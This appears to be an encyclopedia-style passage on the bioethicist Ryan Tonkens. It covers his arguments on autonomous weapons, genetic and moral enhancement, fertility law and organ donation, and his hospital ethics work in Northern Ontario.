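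The older questions have limits. A weapon may be legal only because states haven't yet banned it, and many people once considered poison gas a legitimate weapon. Just war theory assumes that some wars are permissible, which a strict pacifist denies. Asking whether robots would make war more ethical compares one way of fighting with another and leaves out the option of not fighting.

Tonkens's earlier work suggests the answer is yes, though this is an inference from that work, not a report of his conclusion. Under his consistency constraint, engineers who think it wrong to kill people in war could not build a robot to do it for them. But most engineers who work on weapons are not pacifists, so this argument would apply to very few of them.

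Self-defence provides a better argument. People often excuse a soldier for killing because the soldier's own life was in danger. A robot has no life to lose, and Arkin himself wrote in 2020 that it has no inherent right of self-defence. Anyone who wants a robot to kill therefore needs another justification, and the obvious one is defending other people. If gunmen attacked a field hospital and a robot could stop them only by shooting, a pacifist robot would let the patients die. A strict pacifist may accept that, but most people would not.

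Pacifist robots would also do little about the problem that worried Arkin. In the invented example, an army whose robots refused to fight would still send its soldiers into all 1,000 engagements, and they would still make 50 unlawful attacks. Tonkens could reply that the army shouldn't be fighting at all. That reply reflects their deepest disagreement, because Arkin treats war as a fact that engineers have to work with, whereas the question about pacifism is whether engineers should contribute to war at all.

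### Sparrow's review and the case for a ban

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash, where Tonkens also worked, reviewed the debate in 2016. He cited *The Case Against Robotic Warfare* as a critical evaluation of Arkin's reasons and thanked both Tonkens and Arkin for comments on drafts.

Sparrow gives Arkin more credit than many critics do. He thinks robots will be unable to fight ethically among civilians in cities for the foreseeable future, but might be able to do so against submarines, aircraft or tanks in a defined area. Few civilians are present there, and sensor readings of a tank differ considerably from those of a civilian car. Even there, he says, a robot would struggle to recognise an enemy too badly damaged to be a threat.

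He also questions whether doing better than soldiers is the right standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse this by saying that others kill three. Sparrow argues that we can reasonably expect soldiers to obey the rules perfectly, because in a clear sense they could. Sending a machine that will predictably break the rules makes sense only if all that matters is the number of civilian deaths. This argument is stronger as a point about blame than as a guide to choosing between soldiers and robots. If a commander knows that the available troops will kill more civilians than the available robots, that fact is still relevant to the choice, even if the troops are expected to obey the rules perfectly.

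Tonkens's argument about the war as a whole doesn't depend on this higher standard. He can grant Arkin's standard, which judges weapons by the number of civilians they spare, and still object that Arkin has left some civilians out of the count.

Sparrow's own case for a ban rests on respect. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that people must treat their enemies as persons, even in war. If the robot does the killing, nobody relates to the victim in that way. But an officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates doesn't know the victims either, so Sparrow admits that the robot may be just another tool. He then argues from what using such a tool expresses. Surveys show strong public hostility to robots that kill people, and he reads this as a shared belief that sending one treats human beings like vermin.

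*Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply with the same title in the same journal, argues that the contrast with accepted weapons is illusory. Sparrow's argument is vulnerable here because it depends on public attitudes. He concedes in a note that people may get used to these weapons, as they did to artillery and submarines, and that his objection would then no longer apply. Tonkens's worry about more frequent wars would remain, since governments might fight more readily once the public accepted the weapons.

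States have not agreed to ban autonomous weapons. The 128 parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 but failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a *Guardian* report, says they settled for drafting by consensus an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

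## Bioethics, from genetic enhancement to hospital practice

While writing about moral machines, Tonkens was also arguing with John Harris, a British philosopher who thinks parents have a moral duty to enhance their children genetically when they can. In *Getting better all the time*, Harris bases this duty on the principles of doing good and not doing harm. One of his examples is work in David Baltimore's laboratory at Caltech on engineering resistance to HIV and cancer into cells. Harris counts this as enhancement because it takes people beyond normal human functioning, even though its purpose is to prevent disease.

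The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that children have no say in a genetic change and cannot revise it later. Harris answers that children don't consent to vaccination either. They also can't consent to going without an enhancement, so parents who refuse one choose for the child as much as parents who accept one.

### The missing evidence

Parents can have the duty Harris describes only if genetic enhancement is safe and makes the child's life better. In *Good parents would not fulfil their obligation to genetically enhance their unborn children* (2011), Tonkens argues that nobody has the evidence to say whether it meets these conditions. To get that evidence, researchers would have to alter unborn children and see how they turned out. But anyone who approves that research has already assumed that altering unborn children is permissible, which is part of what the evidence was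 meant to settle. Tonkens calls this predicament "empirical blindness". He concludes that a consequence-based theory like Harris's only pushes the moral question back a step.

He also argues that even if the research were legal, which he says it was not, parents would have good reason to keep their own child out of it, especially out of the first groups. The duty therefore can't apply without evidence that will never be gathered if all parents are good ones.

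Harris's reasoning is less circular than Tonkens suggests. Companies test drugs on people before anyone knows whether doctors should prescribe them, and a committee that approves such a trial assumes only that the trial is permissible. It could approve a trial of enhancement on the same basis after good results in animals. But adult volunteers accept the risks for themselves, and a sick child in a trial may have no better hope, whereas a healthy embryo has no disease to weigh against the risk. Tonkens could therefore rely on the rule in research ethics that healthy children should not bear serious risks for the benefit of later children, which is plausible whether or not Harris's reasoning is circular.

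One of Harris's own arguments also helps Tonkens. Habermas had feared that enhanced people would feel they shared the authorship of their lives with someone else. Harris dismissed this as speculation, and wrote that if we can't know either way, we have no basis for a decision. Tonkens can say the same about the benefits of enhancement. Harris's best answer is that some benefits are hardly in doubt, since avoiding cancer is clearly good for a child. But researchers would still need a trial to learn whether a particular alteration prevents cancer, and what else it does.

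In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from gene-edited embryos, twins whose genes he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV, which is close to the benefit Harris had in mind. The births show that experiments nobody should have done can still produce evidence. Despite the outrage, many scientists and bioethicists continued to advocate clinical uses of such editing. Malmqvist (2021), in *Clinical trials of germline gene editing*, argues that the trials would probably exploit people in a vulnerable situation, because the risks and burdens would be substantial. This objection differs from Tonkens's, but both concern the research rather than the finished technique.

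If the technique became safe, Tonkens's first conclusion would no longer apply, since he limited it to the present, and his advice to parents would be much weaker. The duty might then be quite demanding. *Affecting future individuals*, a paper on editing embryos, argues that prospective parents need not transfer a particular embryo to the womb, but that if they do, they must treat it first, since it will become a person with an interest in not being made worse off by its parents' choices. This argument concerns curing disease. Extending it to improving memory would require showing that an ordinary memory leaves a child worse off in the relevant sense.

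### Moral enhancement from the parents' side

Harris supports most kinds of enhancement, but he objected when Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu proposed using biology to make people morally better. They defend the proposal against him in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011). They begin by claiming that causing great harm is easier than doing equally great good. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many.

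Technology has made this difference more dangerous. A few states can already destroy the world with nuclear weapons, and Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will gain comparable power this century, for example through biological weapons. Among so many people, some will be wicked enough to use it. The worst outcome is what they call Ultimate Harm, which would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They think moral education is probably too weak to prevent this, so scientists should look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

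Tonkens replied in "My child will never initiate Ultimate Harm", published online in 2014 and in print the next year. He discusses only prenatal genetic methods and leaves open whether other methods, such as drugs, would be more acceptable. He argues that we should judge these methods from the standpoint of the parents, not of society or the state. Parents may reasonably assume their child will not grow up depraved, and have reason to avoid the research that moral enhancement would require.

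Some invented numbers show why the standpoint matters. Suppose that one child in ten million would later attempt Ultimate Harm, and that the genetic procedure seriously injures one child in a thousand. About 130 million children are born each year, so the state would expect 13 of them to become attackers, any of whom might end human life. It could decide that stopping them justified injuring 130,000 children. For any one couple, the procedure is 10,000 times more likely to injure their child than to stop that child from attempting Ultimate Harm.

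The research would also be unusually hard. A trial with 10,000 children would almost certainly include no future attackers, so it couldn't show that the procedure prevents attacks. Researchers would have to measure something else, such as generosity, and wait decades to see how the children behaved as adults. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 85 articles and found that remarkably little of the debate dealt with safety, risks and side effects. It lists only three key articles on whether such experiments are permissible, given that a lack of virtue is not a disease. Tonkens was therefore working on a neglected part of the problem.

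Persson and Savulescu have two good replies. The first is that their argument doesn't depend only on people who intend harm. They think human moral psychology evolved for small groups with simple tools and is poorly suited to the modern world, and they also mention negligence as a danger. Parents who are confident that their daughter won't be a mass murderer can still expect her to be as biased and careless as most people.

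The other is that reasonable choices by each family can add up to a disaster for all of them. A couple's child will live among everyone else's children, so the couple might refuse to volunteer but vote for a programme that covered everybody. According to Specker and colleagues, Persson and Savulescu have argued for making moral enhancement obligatory. Tonkens's standpoint explains why their proposal would need compulsion, but it doesn't show that compulsion would be wrong. His objection to the research is more useful against compulsion, because a government can't justify a compulsory programme before someone has tested the procedure on children.

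A safe and effective procedure would change the result. Parents buy car seats although they don't expect to crash, and even a very small chance of raising a mass murderer would be reason enough to accept a free and harmless precaution. The remaining dispute would be about freedom. Harris worried that enhancement would take away the freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu answer that if freedom is compatible with our actions being causally determined, enhancement just makes people do what they think right more often. If it isn't compatible, our freedom will limit how well enhancement can work.

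### Good parents and gene editing

By 2015, Tonkens's argument had become entirely about what parents should do. "Parental virtue and prenatal genetic alteration research" asks what a good parent would decide about alterations for any purpose, including medical ones. Such a parent wants the child's life as a whole to go well, but with current techniques nobody can say whether an alteration would help. Tonkens concludes that good parents have compelling reason to refuse, especially in the first wave of research and when the purpose is not medical.

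He holds this view even if the alteration turns out to benefit the child. This makes sense if we judge parents by what they could have known. A father who drives home drunk with his daughter in the car has done something terrible even if she arrives safely.

The paper's keywords include procreative beneficence, a principle that Savulescu proposed in 2001. *Great minds think different* explains it as the principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life, given the available information. This conflicts with Tonkens's view less than it seems to, because leaving an embryo unaltered may have the best expected result when the information is poor, and selecting one embryo over another doesn't expose a child to the risks of an alteration.

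Disease is a harder case for Tonkens. Good parents of a dying child often enter the child in a trial of an unproven drug, and parents whose embryos all carry a fatal disorder might reason the same way. He could reply that they don't have to transfer any of those embryos. But then his standard of good parenting would require some couples to give up having a genetically related child, which is a lot to ask.

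Another objection is that medicine would stop advancing if nobody were willing to try untested techniques. When Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation, was born in 1978, nobody knew how such children would develop, yet few people now think her parents lacked virtue. But she would not have existed without the technique, whereas a healthy embryo can become a healthy child without alteration.

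Tonkens limits his verdict to current and foreseeable technology, so it would have to be reconsidered if gene editing became safe. He would then need to say more about flourishing, the subject of his 2019 talk at Lakehead University, because a safe change might still serve the parents' ambitions more than the child.

Tonkens (2021) takes up safe editing more directly in *Vulnerable groups and the hollow promise of benefit from human gene editing*, arguing that the debate has neglected groups such as Indigenous people in rural and remote parts of Canada. Some of them may have good reasons to turn gene editing down, even if it works well, carries little risk and costs little. If they do use it, he expects it to do them little good, because it doesn't address the causes of their most pressing problems. For example, editing their children's genes won't help much if people are ill because their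 water is unsafe or the nearest hospital is a flight away. This is a strong argument about priorities, but it doesn't apply to a family in the same community with a serious inherited disease. The communities themselves would have to say how many people would refuse gene editing.

### Fertility patients and organ donors

Tonkens asks much less of parents when he considers what the law may require. In 2018 he opposed a law in Victoria that required fertility patients to pass criminal record and child protection checks. In his paper, listed by PhilArchive, he calls this discrimination "infertilitism" and argues that needing help to conceive doesn't indicate whether someone will be a minimally decent parent. A defender of the law could reply that the state can check clinic patients without much intrusion, while checking everyone who conceives at home would be intolerable. That explains why the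 state treats the two groups differently, but it doesn't show that fertility patients are more dangerous to children.

*Misusing uteruses?* (2020) considers whether clinics should screen womb transplant candidates for how well they would raise a child. The case for screening is stronger here because donated wombs are scarce. Tonkens probably still opposes it, since "infertilitism" is one of the paper's keywords. He is more critical of patients who deliberately abandon their surplus embryos at a clinic, arguing in a 2016 paper that this is always avoidable and is unfair to the clinic that has to store the embryos.

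His work on organs often starts from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can. People may already donate a kidney while alive. In 2018 Tonkens argued that selling one for effective altruistic reasons is morally no different, so the law should allow it. A seller might give the money to a charity that saves lives, and so help others besides the recipient. One worry is that a poor person could claim this motive while selling out of need, but a law could deal with this by sending the payment straight to the charity.

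A longer paper in 2021 argues that effective altruism offers ways to increase the supply of organs and reduce the demand for them while protecting the global poor. Governments could adopt many of these measures without their citizens becoming effective altruists. His 2023 chapter on medical assistance in dying, the Canadian term for assisted suicide and euthanasia, concerns patients who want to donate their organs after death. Tonkens rejects three objections to the practice, but spends most of the chapter on proposals meant to protect patients from pressure by keeping the decision to die separate from the decision to donate.

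### Bioethicist in Northern Ontario

Tonkens works at Lakehead University's Centre for Health Care Ethics in Thunder Bay. The university announced his appointment in March 2019, saying he applies a virtue-based approach. It listed his research interests as the organ shortage, transplantation, assisted reproduction, and discrimination related to new health technologies. His job was to provide ethics education and support to the centre's 22 partner institutions, and to work with the Northern Ontario School of Medicine, Confederation College and Pioneer Ridge, a long-term care home. He is also an associate professor at the medical school, now called NOSM University, and an adjunct in Lakehead's philosophy department.

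SNNewsWatch's *Professionals tackle making the right ethical decisions in health care* describes Tonkens's tour of regional hospitals for the centre's 25th anniversary. The tour was probably in 2023, since Lakehead University's *Events* lists a 20th anniversary lecture in May 2018. Tonkens's first example was a patient or care home resident who seems to be making a harmful choice. Staff have to work out whether the person understands the choice and is making it willingly. Cathy Eady, chief executive of the hospital in Nipigon, added that people with dementia can be capable of deciding at some points in a day and not at others. If patients are capable, she said, the decision is theirs even when staff disagree.

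Privacy is a particular problem in small towns. Tonkens said health workers meet patients' relatives in the grocery store or the bank, where people ask them for news. Eady pointed out that the person asking may be a neighbour who knows the worker's own family. A virtue-based approach seems well suited to this, because the rule against disclosing information is clear but doesn't cover how a nurse can keep a confidence without being cold to a worried neighbour.

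Eady also said that bioethicists are not "ethics police" and that ethics has no right or wrong answers. The second remark fits poorly with Tonkens's papers, in which he calls some choices unacceptable. But he can believe some answers are better than others and still think his job in a hospital is to help the staff and the patient reach an answer.

He has given several talks in the centre's free webinar series, and in March 2023 he moderated a session on rural health ethics. One aim of the session, according to Lakehead University's *An Introduction to Rural Health Ethics* (2023), was to show how a rural perspective might improve traditional ethical theories. In January 2025, he looked back on six years in the post. TBNewsWatch's *How to Resolve Ethical Dilemmas* (2025) says that he planned to use the example of substitute decision-making, in which someone decides for a patient who can't.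 He also planned to argue that resolving a dilemma takes "value convergence" and "suspension of disbelief". The notice doesn't define either term, but the first may mean finding values that the family and the doctors share, and the second may mean taking someone's view seriously before judging it.

### AI in his current work

As of June 2026, his Lakehead University profile listed his research interests as the philosophy of technology and the ethics of AI and robotics, none of which appeared in the 2019 announcement. He may have returned to his older subject, or the two lists may have been written for different readers.

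Tonkens had also kept publishing on robots during this time. In 2015 he and Marc Champagne responded to Sparrow's argument that nobody could fairly be blamed for what an autonomous military robot does. They proposed that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they called a "blank check". They defended the idea again in 2023, comparing it with other positions on responsibility for harm by robots. The proposal gives victims someone to hold to account. But accepting blame beforehand doesn't make a person guilty of something they could neither foresee nor prevent, so the proposal works better for deciding who must answer for the harm and pay compensation than for deciding who deserves punishment.

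In a 2015 chapter on assisted dying, Tonkens asked whether robots or AI should have a role in it and whether they could make it more ethical. He gave a broader webinar on AI in health care in January 2024. According to Lakehead University's *Ethics and AI in Health Care in the North* (2024), he planned to survey current uses, introduce the ethical issues and examine them from the perspective of Northern Ontario. The webinar series returned to the subject in April 2026 with a session on compassion and the limits of automation, presented by Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon of Simon Fraser University, according to Lakehead's *When Patients Thank the AI* (2026).
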